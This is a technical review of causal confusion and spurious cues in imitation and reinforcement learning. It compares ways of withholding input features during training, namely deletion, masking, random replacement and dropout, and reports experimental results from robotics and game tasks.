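# Restricting which input features a policy may use in training: robustness to spurious cues and the cost to task performance

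## Policies, input features and spurious cues

A policy is the rule an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, uses to turn what it observes into an action. The rule is usually a neural network, which researchers train either to maximize a reward or to imitate recordings of an expert. Some components of the network's input may correlate with the right action during training without being the reason it is right. A policy that relies on such a component can do very well in training and then fail when that correlation no longer holds. One remedy is to restrict the input by withholding the component during training, but this hurts performance whenever the component also carries information the task needs.

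*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the standard description of the setting. At each time step, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and the next state. The return is the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones counting for less: G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. The state is very often a list of readings, such as the latest joint angles and velocities in the chapter's example of a robot arm that picks up and places objects. Each entry in such a list is a feature, and so is a camera view or the colour of a traffic light.

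Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise expected return. The agent tries actions, and training shifts the policy towards those that brought more reward. Imitation learning uses an expert's recorded behaviour instead of a reward. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats the recordings as labelled examples and trains a network to predict the expert's action from the state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the objective as a mismatch between the expert's action probabilities and the policy's, averaged over the states that the expert visited.

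That average leaves out the states the policy will visit. Once the policy runs, its actions determine what it observes next, and a small mistake can lead it to a state the expert never visited. A difference between the situations in training and in use is called a distribution shift. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates a known bound. Over T steps, a cloned policy with error rate ε can make on the order of T²ε mistakes in the worst case, while a method that can keep asking the expert for corrections makes at most about Tε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, these bounds are about 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes.

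### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment that later papers often repeat. Suppose two networks are trained on recordings of a human driver to imitate the driver. The first gets an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. The second gets the same image with the dashboard masked. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the second drives properly on the road. The first has learned to brake when the indicator is on, using an effect of braking as if it were the cause.

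Such a policy can look accurate on the driver's data. For example, suppose the driver brakes during 10 of every 100 time steps, in one unbroken run, and the light at each step shows whether the brake was on one step earlier. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on gets 98 of the 100 steps right. It misses the first step of the run, when the light is still off, and brakes for one step too long at the end. The missed first step is the one that matters, because the light starts off when the policy itself drives, so the policy never brakes and the light never turns on.

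The light is a spurious cue: a feature that predicts the right action in training but does not determine it, so that the prediction can fail elsewhere. Causal confusion is a policy's reliance on a spurious cue in place of what really determines the right action, here the pedestrian or the car ahead. (The text of the 2019 paper also uses the term "causal misidentification".)

An agent that trains on reward would probably not learn to rely on the brake light in this way, because it does its own driving during training and crashes would lower its return. It can still learn to rely on a cue that holds throughout the training environment. If the goal is always in the same corner, heading for the corner earns as much reward as heading for the goal, and the two behaviors differ only when someone moves the goal.

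Causal inference has a notation for this distinction, do(·), which denotes an intervention. An intervention sets a feature to a chosen value, cutting its link with whatever normally produces it. In the invented numbers, p(brake | light on) is 0.9, because the driver is braking in nine of the ten steps at which the light is on. To find p(brake | do(light on)), one would wire the indicator to a switch and turn it on at random moments. The driver would ignore it, so the probability would be 0.1, the same as at any other time. If a pedestrian were put in the road at random moments, however, the driver would brake. De Haan and colleagues model distribution shift as intervention on the state. They prove, under mild assumptions, that a model which matches the expert under every such intervention must depend on exactly the features that cause the expert's actions.

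Spencer and colleagues think this diagnosis is wrong. In the 2019 paper's set-ups, the learner can observe everything that influences both the state and the action, so there is no hidden confounder, and p(a|s) equals p(a|do(s)) for the state as a whole. Behavioural cloning would then find the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation. They attribute the fault to limited data or too weak a model, and say that feedback from the policy's own actions makes it worse. The invented numbers fit this explanation fairly well. A network given both the road and the light as input can separate the two only by using steps with a hazard ahead and the light off, which are one in every hundred. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) keeps the causal vocabulary and treats the road hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

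Both sides agree that the policy relies on a feature whose correlation with the correct action no longer holds in deployment. Their dispute matters mostly for choosing a remedy. If the problem is a shortage of data, better data should help and the policy could keep the feature.

### More input, worse behaviour

Spencer and colleagues trace the symptom to Pomerleau's 1989 work on neural-network driving and a 2006 paper by Muller and others on steering an off-road robot. In 2019, de Haan and colleagues explained it in terms of causes and showed in a controlled demonstration that giving a policy more information can make it behave worse. They also introduced the idea of withholding features to cure causal confusion.

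The experiments used five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill; Hopper, in which a one-legged robot must hop forward; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, an expert was trained by reinforcement learning and recorded, and policies were then trained to imitate the recordings from two versions of the input. One version included the expert's previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small digit on the screen in the Atari games. The other replaced the extra number with random noise and left the digit off the Atari screens. Both versions used the same network architecture and demonstrations.

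The extra information made the cloned policies perform worse, even though it was accurate. Policies trained without it approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. Yet every policy had close to zero error on expert data held out from training. In Pong, the policy with the previous action in its input had a lower held-out loss than the policy without it, but scored worse when it played.

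The experimenters had planted this cue, so the result shows that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. As an example that nobody had planted, they used *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). It tested whether an overhead view, reconstructed from a dashboard camera, helps a network drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In one variation, the team drew the car's own recent path into the overhead view.

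| Overhead view | Car's own history | Validation perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Facing the direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
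| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

"Intervention" has its everyday meaning in this table: the game's built-in driver takes over when the car has been stuck for 30 seconds. The perplexity column measures how badly the network predicts the expert's actions on held-out data, so lower is better. (It is really an average negative log-likelihood, which is why it can fall below 1.)

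De Haan and colleagues reproduce the two rows for the direction-of-travel view. The network with history predicted the expert better than the one without (0.834 against 0.989) but drove worse. It covered 144.92 between interventions, against 268.95, and needed 2.94 interventions per 100 metres, against 1.30. The spreads are wide and overlap, so these two rows alone would be weak evidence, but the north-up rows show the same reversal, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to behavioural cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data, while de Haan and colleagues attribute it to causal confusion. The driving figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

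### Why held-out data do not reveal the fault

Researchers usually check a cloned policy by measuring how well it predicts the expert's actions in held-out recordings. Those recordings come from the same driver in the same car, so the brake light and the brake go together just as they do in the training data, and the check doesn't penalize a policy for using the light. De Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input in MountainCar carries about the expert's next action. The two features that determine the action carried 0.707 and 0.377 bits, and the planted previous action carried 0.654, so the spurious cue predicts the action better than one of the real causes does. Exposing the cue requires testing the policy in states that arise when it is acting itself, and an expert's recordings contain few of those.

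Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied what they consider the most frequent form of the fault. A policy that receives several recent frames can infer the expert's last action and repeat it. For a car waiting at a red light, repeating the last action is correct at every step until the light turns green, so a policy that only did this would never set off. They looked for this repetition in six simulated robot tasks, without adding any spurious cues, by training a second network to predict each action from the previous nine. In Hopper, the network's squared error was 0.0086 on the expert's runs and 0.0011 on the cloned policy's, so the clone was far more repetitive than the expert. The error was lower for the clone in all six tasks. Some cloned policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, never started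 moving.

In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot enter a seven-digit password by pressing buttons, which required it to track how many it had already pressed. They added a training target that forced the network to extract this count from past frames. The network's accuracy at reading the count rose on unseen expert recordings but fell from 86% to 18% on the robot's own runs, and the success rate dropped from 55.5% to 19.0%. The robot needed the count, but the network had learned a way of reading it from the images that worked only on histories like the expert's.

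Newer policies have changed part of the 2019 findings. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that older regression-based policies repeat themselves more than the expert does, while diffusion policies, which generate a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise, make too little use of past actions. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies and report that long histories do much less harm than earlier work had suggested, given enough demonstrations and a suitable architecture. This is roughly what Spencer and colleagues would have predicted. With few demonstrations, the old pattern returned. In one assembly task, a longer history lowered both the held-out loss and the success rate, although this result comes from a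 single training run. *Workspace Models* (2026) still lists causal confusion among the risks of long histories.

Spurious cues unrelated to history still cause failures in current systems. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that must pull a book off a shelf horizontally if the book is free and vertically if another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, each motion mostly appeared with one background colour. When tested against the colour paired with the horizontal pull, the robot succeeded 44% of the time, and it often pulled horizontally and brought the upper book down. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports a similar failure in large robot models that take instructions in words. The baseline model follows a visual cue when it conflicts with the instruction.

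A misleading cue can be removed from a policy's input. Removing the brake light does not hurt driving, because the road is still in view and shows everything the driver was responding to. History is harder to remove because it can contain information the task requires. A single frame from a forward-facing camera does not show how fast the car ahead is moving, and the password robot cannot know which button comes next without some record of how many it has pressed. De Haan and colleagues searched for the subset of features that a policy should keep, which assumes that some subset is good enough for the whole task. The question is how much robustness a policy gains when training withholds a feature, and how much of its task it can then no longer do.

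## Why a feature can help in one state and mislead in another

De Haan and colleagues looked for one set of features to keep throughout a task, but in *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue that the right set can change from state to state. They use an example from Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) of a system that decides how urgently patients need care. Because heart attacks often come with arm pain, the system learns to treat arm pain as a sign of an emergency, and then recommends emergency care for someone with a minor arm injury. The system should ignore arm pain when the patient is having a heart attack, since the heart attack is reason enough for urgent care, but should use it to help decide the treatment when the patient has injured an arm.

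The system learns to associate arm pain with heart problems from heart patients, for whom relying on that association does little harm, but it then makes a mistake with patients who have injured arms. Deleting arm pain from the input would prevent the mistake, but it would also remove information the system needs to treat the injury. Whether arm pain is relevant therefore depends on which patients the system is treating. More generally, a feature is relevant only relative to a region, meaning a set of states S*.

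### Four kinds of irrelevance

"Irrelevant" has several senses, and a feature may be irrelevant in one but not another. To define these senses, we split the state s into the feature in question, y, and all other features, x. We write Q*(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

A feature is irrelevant to the best action in a region if, at every state there, some action is optimal whatever value the feature takes. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, call this policy irrelevance:

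∃a ∀y′ ∀a′: Q*((x, y′), a) ≥ Q*((x, y′), a′)

The taxi problem, a standard test, illustrates this. A taxi on a 5 × 5 grid picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drives to a destination, which is also one of the landmarks. While the passenger is waiting, the destination doesn't affect the taxi's best move.

A feature is irrelevant to the future if the next reward and the next values of the other features have the same probabilities whatever the feature's value. This must hold for every action, both in the region and in every state the agent can reach from it. *Learning Compact Models for Planning with Exogenous Processes* (Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez, 2019) gives the example of a household robot, which can ignore the weather when doing the laundry but not when mowing the lawn. Any feature that passes this test is also irrelevant to the best action, but a feature can be irrelevant to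 the best action and still fail the test. The waiting passenger's destination fails because it determines how long the ride will be, and the taxi loses one point for each move.

A feature is redundant if the other features determine its value. Suppose the taxi's input gives its position twice, as a row and column and as a cell number from 1 to 25. Either version can be removed, but removing both leaves the input without the taxi's position. Jong and Stone make this point about a duplicated variable, where each copy is irrelevant given the other. So two features that each pass a test for irrelevance on their own may not be safe to drop together.

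Finally, a feature y can be a spurious cue, like the brake light. In the training data, the probability of the best action, p(a* | y), changes with y, but p(a* | do(y)), the probability when y is set by intervention, does not. A network can lower its training error by using a spurious cue, while an irrelevant feature offers no lasting benefit. According to the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), standard reinforcement learning agents exploit any feature that correlates with reward, whether or not the link is causal.

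| Feature and region | Irrelevant to the best action | Irrelevant to the future | Redundant | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination, passenger waiting | yes | no | no | no |
| Destination, passenger aboard | no | no | no | no |
| Weather, robot doing laundry | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cell number, row and column also given | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Brake light, road in view | yes | yes | no | yes |

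Whether a redundant feature is safe to use depends on why it agrees with the others. The row and column determine the cell number arithmetically, so the three always agree. If the cell number came from a second sensor, a fault could make it disagree with the row and column, and a policy that had learned to rely on it would be relying on a spurious cue.

### When the policy creates the cue

A feature can also be redundant only along the routes an agent usually takes. As training goes on, the policy settles on a few routes, and along these the agent can use one feature in place of another, even though the first does not determine the second. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call the resulting problem policy confounding.

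The Frozen T-Maze is a small grid with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. The agent can always see its location, but it sees a green or purple signal only at the start and has to remember it. It gets a reward of +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal and −1 for reaching the other, and it loses 0.1 on each step.

Early in training the agent wanders, so its location reveals little about the signal, and it has to remember the colour to choose the right goal. Later it learns the shortest route to each goal, moving up first after a green signal and down first after a purple one. From then on, being on the upper path implies that the signal was green, so the agent can forget the signal after its first move and still collect the full reward.

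To push agents off these routes, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip between the upper and lower paths. The trained agents could then no longer choose the correct goal. They could have reached all the same positions in the original maze, so the failure did not come from unfamiliar surroundings.

To see which features the policy network was using, the team also switched the colour of the signal in the agent's remembered observations, left everything else alone, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch changed them at the top right of the maze, next to the goals, so the agent had learned to use the right feature there. By 100,000 steps the agent had stopped using it there, and the switch had a larger effect at the starting cell than before.

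The definitions behind this are fairly simple. A state representation Φ keeps some features and drops the rest. It is Markov if the kept features are enough to predict the next reward and their own next values in every state, or in other words if the dropped features are irrelevant to the future. It is minimal if nothing more can go. It is π-Markov if the prediction works for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there. In the maze, the minimal representation consists of the signal and the location, but under the optimal policy the location alone is π-Markov after the first move. A policy π confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

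R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch appears in the probabilities of the next state. The left side covers only those states with the given feature values that π visits, while the right side covers all states with those values. On the agent's usual routes, being at the green goal means a reward of +1. If someone places the agent there, the reward is +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

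Suau and colleagues prove that if a π-Markov representation uses fewer features than a minimal Markov representation, the policy has confounded the smaller representation. Without confounding, it would be Markov in every state, so the larger one would not be minimal.

They tested two learning methods on the maze and two other grid worlds, with ten runs each. PPO, which learns only from the current policy's experience, failed off the usual routes in all three. Its return in the altered environments rose at first, then fell once the agent had committed to a route. DQN, which also learns from stored experience gathered by earlier policies, stayed optimal when it could store 100,000 experiences but got worse when it could store only 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the maze but did not help in Key2Door, where the agent must fetch a key from one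 end of a corridor to open a door at the other. Lyle and colleagues likewise found that many reinforcement learning algorithms become causally confused when they explore too little.

In the 2023 version of Key2Door, the agent had to remember whether it had the key. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) adds an indicator for the key to the input, so the agent no longer needs memory. An agent that always starts from the same place can still learn to ignore the indicator and go by location. In three simple environments, agents trained on raw action values failed when they were off their usual routes, while agents trained on advantages (an action's value minus the average value of the state) could handle those situations. Suau proves that using advantages shrinks the updates for situations the agent meets often. Advantages can't fully solve the problem, because PPO normally uses them too and still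 failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau also reports that batch size and the scaling of advantages can change what the agent learns.

All of this evidence comes from tiny grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how much policy confounding matters in realistic settings. They cite earlier reports of what looks like the same problem, including game-playing agents that chose actions based on background clouds or the game's timer.

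Withholding features would help with some of these cues but not others. Suau and colleagues describe a grid in which the agent sees both its location and the number of steps it has taken. If it always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, it can choose each move from the step count alone. No minimal representation includes the step count, so a designer could withhold it without hurting task performance. In the T-Maze, though, the misleading feature is the agent's location, and the agent can't find its way without it.

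### Different variables for different subtasks

Local irrelevance can also be useful, and researchers used it long before anyone described causal confusion in these terms. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) divides a task into subtasks that each use only the variables they need. The taxi problem has 25 taxi positions, five places for the passenger (four landmarks and the taxi) and four destinations, which makes 500 states. The programmer splits the job into Get, which fetches the passenger, and Put, which delivers the passenger. Both use a third subtask, Navigate(t), which drives the taxi to landmark t.

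| Part of the task | What it needs to know | Values stored with all variables | Values stored with only those needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate(t) | taxi's position, target t | 8,000 | 400 |
| Get | taxi's position, passenger's location | 1,000 | 104 |
| Put | taxi's position, destination | 1,000 | 104 |
| Choosing between Get and Put | passenger's location, destination | 1,000 | 16 |
| Single actions | whether a pick-up or put-down is legal | 3,000 | 8 |
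| Total | | 14,000 | 632 |

Ordinary Q-learning, which learns one value for each action in each state, needs 6 × 500 = 3,000 values. Splitting the task therefore makes the table more than four times as large, and ignoring variables then cuts it to about a fifth of the ordinary size. Ordinary Q-learning can't shrink its table this way, because each variable matters somewhere in the task.

Some of the savings depend on not discounting later rewards. Choosing between Get and Put takes only 16 values because Get always ends with the taxi at the passenger's landmark, wherever it started. With discounting, the length of the drive would change the value of later rewards, so the taxi's starting position would matter.

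Dietterich also gives an example of a feature that doesn't affect the best action but does affect future reward. Suppose the taxi burns fuel, and running out carries a penalty of 20 points. Hiding the fuel level from Navigate causes a problem, even though fuel shouldn't affect the route to a given landmark. Navigate sometimes receives the 20-point penalty, but nothing in its input predicts it, so its value estimates can't account for it consistently. Dietterich's solution is for the programmer to split the reward, so that Navigate gets the penalty for each move and the top level, which decides when to refuel, gets the penalty for running out.

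### Why the best action is not enough for learning

In Dietterich's method, a person has to work out what each subtask can ignore. Jong and Stone wanted to learn this from experience. They ran Q-learning on the taxi problem 25 times and used a statistical test to check, in each state, whether one action was best for every destination. When the passenger was waiting at the upper-left landmark, they found that the destination didn't matter at any taxi position. When the passenger was aboard, it mattered everywhere except in four squares at the bottom middle of the map, where driving north is always a best move.

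Deleting the destination wherever it passes this test can go wrong, and Jong and Stone show why with a four-state example. The agent starts with X = 0, and actions A and B both take it to X = 1, where its next action ends the episode. When X = 1, a second variable, Y, distinguishes a good state from a poor one.

- From X = 0, action A pays 0 and leads to the good state, where both actions pay 3.
- From X = 0, action B pays 1 and leads to the poor state, where A pays 0 and B pays 1.

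The best plan is A and then B, for a total of 3 points. It doesn't depend on Y, since A is always best when X = 0 and B is always a best action when X = 1. But Q-learning can't find this plan if Y is hidden during learning, because the good and poor states become one state with a single estimated value, v. At X = 0, action A then appears to be worth 0 + v and action B 1 + v, so the agent picks B whatever v is and gets 2 points instead of 3.

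*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman, 2006) sets out what states must share to be merged safely. If they share only a best action, both planning and Q-learning can settle on a suboptimal policy. If they also share the value of that action, planning finds an optimal policy. Q-learning's estimates may keep fluctuating, but the actions with the highest estimates are optimal. If the states share the optimal value of every action, Q-learning converges to the correct values. In the four-state example, B is a best action in both the good state and the poor one, but it is worth 3 in the good state and 1 in the poor one, so either of the two stricter conditions would keep them separate.

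The problem arises when a method judges an action by the estimated value of the state it leads to. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search for a policy directly may still work. Behavioural cloning also avoids the problem, because it estimates no values.

Even for Q-learning, hiding a variable is not always harmful. Nothing the taxi does before the pick-up can change the destination, so hiding the destination until then affects the value estimates of every route to the passenger equally. In the four-state example, by contrast, the agent's action sets Y, so hiding Y hides the consequence of that action. Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez leave out only variables that the agent cannot affect, and they note that estimates made without variables it can affect would depend on how the agent behaved while gathering the data. Their analysis also suggests keeping some variables that have no direct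 effect on reward, if changes in them correlate with changes in variables that do.

Jong and Stone ignore Y only inside an option, an action that can last for many time steps. The option can start anywhere in the region where Y seems irrelevant, and it has its own policy, which uses only the other features. It ends when the agent leaves the region, and at each step inside the region it has a 1% chance of ending anyway, which lets the agent escape from a bad option. A higher-level learner still uses every feature and chooses among the ordinary actions and the options. When an option ends, its policy receives a bonus equal to the higher-level learner's estimate of the value of the full state it has reached, including Y.

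In the four-state example, suppose an option that ignores Y covers all four states. Its policy may still choose B at the start. But the option earns 2 points there, while plain action A leads to 3, so the higher-level policy learns to take A. A mistaken option slows learning somewhat but does not rule out the best policy.

Jong and Stone tested this on 10 × 10 taxi maps with random walls, using rules about irrelevance learned on the original map. Over 25 trials, the learner with options reached an optimal policy much faster than the one without. In their talk slides, they mark only one of the four rules as good, the one about the destination. They attribute two others to testing or classification errors and describe the last as specific to the original task. The learner with options was fast despite three bad rules, which is good evidence that the safeguard works, at least on small grids.

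Jong and Stone wanted faster learning, and their safeguard works because the higher-level learner keeps every feature. If one of those features is a spurious cue, that learner can still rely on it. Protecting a policy from the cue requires withholding it from every part of the policy that acts in the region, which leaves a value-learning agent without the higher-level learner's correction.

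## Ways to withhold a feature during training

### Deleting the feature

The simplest way to withhold a feature is to build the network without an input for it. The learned function can then depend on the feature only if other inputs carry the same information.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* tests feature deletion on CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Four core features give the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The experimenters added eight spurious features, which correlated with the best action during training and became pure noise at test time. A standard PPO agent received all 12 features, while a version called CausalPPO received only the four core ones. They repeated the test with a longer pole and a heavier one.

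| Pole | Features received | Return while the cue holds | Return when the cue is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 core | 500 | 500 |
| Standard | all 12 | 416 | 15 |
| Twice as long | 4 core | 487 | 487 |
| Twice as long | all 12 | 460 | 23 |
| Three times as heavy | 4 core | 346 | 347 |
| Three times as heavy | all 12 | 490 | 14 |

The agent with all 12 features lost at least 95% of its return when the cue broke. CausalPPO couldn't lose any, because its inputs were the same in both tests. With the heavy pole, though, it scored 144 points less than the standard agent while the cue held, probably because the cue made the task easier to learn within the 50,000 training steps. Missing information can't explain the gap, because the four core features fully describe the cart and pole. So deleting a feature can slow learning even when the task doesn't need it.

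CausalPPO deletes the spurious features from both its policy network, which chooses actions, and its value network, which estimates values. An asymmetric actor-critic deletes features only from the policy network (the actor) and leaves them in the value network (the critic). For example, *InsertAnything* (2026), which trains a robot in simulation to insert parts precisely, gives the actor noisy observations and the critic more complete simulation states. Only the actor runs after training, so the finished policy can't use a feature that only the critic received.

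Giving Y only to the critic also solves Jong and Stone's four-state example, in which Q-learning picks the wrong first action if Y is hidden. The critic can then value the good and poor states separately, so the actor learns to choose A without receiving Y.

### Masking with zeros

Masking keeps the feature's place in the input but fills it with a fixed value, usually zero. The network's architecture stays the same, so the set of withheld features can change from one state or episode to the next.

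A unit in the network's first layer computes b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, where b is a constant and wᵢ is the weight on feature xᵢ. The gradient that adjusts wᵢ is proportional to xᵢ. When xᵢ is zero, the feature contributes nothing and its weight gets no update. If the mask keeps xᵢ at zero throughout training, the weight stays at its random starting value (unless the training method shrinks all weights). This is harmless as long as the mask stays on afterwards, but if someone removes it, the real reading is multiplied by a weight that training never adjusted.

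Zero can also be a real reading. When the speed input is zero, the network can't distinguish a stopped car from a hidden speedometer. *Admissable* (Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second input vector, with a 1 for each hidden feature and a 0 for each visible one. The weight on this indicator does get updates when the feature is hidden, so the network can learn a separate response to "absent".

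The indicator matters when the mask varies, as it does for a feature-parametrised policy, a single network trained to act with many different subsets of features. If the mask never changes, the indicator is unnecessary because it would be constant, and b already supplies a constant. Another variant leaves the feature's reading in place and shrinks only the gradient that passes through it, during chosen phases of a task.

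### Replacing the feature with random values

Randomising replaces the feature with a number z drawn independently of the other features x and the right action a. Independence means that p(a, x, z) = p(a, x)p(z), so

p(a | x, z) = p(a, x)p(z) / (p(x)p(z)) = p(a | x)

and therefore E[a | x, z] = E[a | x]. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting E[a | x, z], which doesn't depend on z. Given unlimited data, the ideal predictor ignores z. Unlike masking, randomising also gives the network a reason to reduce its weight on the feature, since any response to z adds error.

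With finite data, z will correlate slightly with the action by chance, typically by about 1/√N for N examples, or 0.1 for 100 examples. If each example keeps the same random value throughout training, a large network can also memorise which value goes with which action. Drawing new values on every pass through the data prevents most of this.

Even with unlimited data, a model takes time to learn to ignore a randomised feature. Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, analyse a linear model that has to learn y = mx + c while also receiving an irrelevant random input d, uniform between 0 and 1. They compute each training step as if data were infinite. The weight on d eventually goes to zero, but d averages ½, so the model can temporarily use it to supply part of the constant c. Their update equations imply that the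 slowest part of the error shrinks about 15 times more slowly than it would without d. If d had mean zero and variance one, its weight would converge as fast as the others, so it makes sense to centre and scale the random values.

The random values also have to cover the range that the real feature will take in use. Suppose a robot trains with random gripper openings between 0 and 4 cm, but its real gripper opens to 8 cm. The network has learned to ignore openings up to 4 cm, but training didn't determine how it responds to 8 cm. One way to avoid this problem is to keep giving the network random values after training, instead of the real openings.

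Independent draws create combinations that can't occur. A robot arm's joint angles determine where its hand is, so a random hand position might put the hand at full stretch while the joint angles describe a folded arm. The network then trains partly on impossible situations. Drawing z from p(z | x), its distribution given the other features x, avoids this. The new z is still independent of the action given x, so the ideal predictor still doesn't use it.

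However, conditional draws can't protect a network from a cue it was using as a shortcut. If x determines the action, they leave the joint distribution of x, z and a unchanged. In the invented braking example, drawing the light at random given the road would on average leave p(brake | light on) at 0.9, while independent draws would lower it to 0.1. The impossible combinations are therefore probably worth accepting when the goal is to protect against shortcuts.

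### Random touch readings on a robot hand

Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Curriculum-based Sensing Reduction in Simulation to Real-World Transfer for In-hand Manipulation*, used random values to remove a policy's dependence on touch. Their robot hand rotates a block in its palm. Touch readings help in simulation, but a single fingertip sensor can cost $15,000. The policy starts with 75 inputs, 13 from touch sensors. Each time the policy's reward passes a threshold, the method removes the touch sensors that the block has triggered least, until none are left.

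A two-step random generator first replaces each removed reading with a draw from a normal distribution. It then passes the whole observation through a layer whose weights it redraws at the start of every training epoch. With probability α, the layer leaves the observation unchanged. Otherwise, its weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(2/(n_in + n_out)), where n_in and n_out are the layer's numbers of inputs and outputs.

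They compared this with replacing the readings with zeros, and with an asymmetric actor-critic whose actor never received touch readings. The table gives success rates over 100 trials with the real hand at three control speeds.

| Treatment of touch readings | Simulation, 30 Hz | Real hand, 30 Hz | Real hand, 10 Hz | Real hand, 5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random values, removed in two stages | 96% | 32% | 58% | 37% |
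| Random values, removed in three stages | 92% | 27% | 49% | 33% |
| Zeros, removed in two stages | 75% | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| Never given to the actor | 84% | 22% | 34% | 25% |

Replacing the sensor readings with zeros worked worse than never providing them. Tao and colleagues argue that a constant doesn't fully remove the policy's dependence on the readings and may make it depend on the constant too. This is plausible, since a weight learned while the sensor was working stops changing once its input is zero, and the rest of the network has to adapt to the missing input.

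However, the random layer also disturbs the readings that the policy keeps. Researchers originally developed such layers to help policies generalise, so some of the gap between 58% and 23% may come from this disturbance. Running the zeros through the same random layer would have separated the two effects.

### Hiding a feature some of the time

Dropout hides a feature in some training examples and shows it in others, so the network has to do reasonably well with and without it. This discourages reliance on the feature without forbidding it.

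For example, suppose the right action y has variance 1, a legitimate reading equals y plus independent noise of variance 1, and a cue equals y exactly. The best linear predictor puts a weight of 1 on the cue and 0 on the reading. If training replaces the cue with zero in a random half of the examples, the best weights become ⅔ on the cue and ⅓ on the reading. The predictor now uses the reading, but a broken cue would still cause large errors. If the reading had no noise, dropout would reduce the cue's weight to zero.

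An indicator that shows when the cue is hidden makes dropout a weaker defence against spurious cues. A flexible network can then rely completely on the cue whenever it is visible and use the reading only when it isn't. Dropout with an indicator is still suitable for a sensor that may fail and report its failure, but it doesn't help if the cue stays visible and becomes wrong.

Dropout is often used to prepare a policy for missing inputs. *InsertAnything* sets the robot's force readings to zero with a fixed probability during training, so that the policy also learns to use pose and motion. It turns dropout off for normal use. *MV-UMI* (2025) hides camera views at random, with a probability that falls exponentially during training. By the end, the policy nearly always has every view, so little discourages it from relying on one of them. Dropout also works on a robot's readings of its own joints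 and gripper.

Choosing the hidden feature uniformly at random can leave a policy heavily dependent on one input. Stahlhofen and colleagues trained simulated walking robots with one feature hidden in each episode, then measured the return with the most damaging feature hidden. They compared uniform choice with a method that hides harmful features more often. Every 5,000 steps, it estimates the average return aᵢ with feature i hidden and sets the probability of hiding that feature in proportion to

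1 / (aᵢ − l + ε)

where l is a lower bound on the return and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Over five runs per robot, this gave better worst-case returns on all three robots. The advantage grew with the number of inputs: 11 for Hopper, 17 for Walker and 105 for Ant. In Ant, the uniformly trained policy did catastrophically badly when it lost its most important feature. With 105 inputs, uniform choice hides each one in fewer than 1% of episodes, so the policy gets very little practice without it. But the method targets whichever feature the policy needs most, and that can just as easily be a real cause of the right action as a spurious cue.

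Dropout does even worse when the cue is spread over many inputs. Wen and colleagues applied dropout to past observations, from which a cloned policy can infer the expert's last action. In five of their six simulated robot tasks, this performed worse than ordinary cloning with the same history. In Walker2d, where the robot walks on two legs, dropout reduced the return from 592 to 283.

### Removing information inside the network

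In a 2020 paper, Wen and colleagues left the input unchanged and removed information about the previous action from the network's internal representation. They couldn't delete the previous action from the input because it wasn't a separate feature there. The policies received joint positions from two time steps but no velocities, so they needed both steps to work out how fast the robot was moving. Deleting the earlier step lowered the Walker2d return from 592 to 363.

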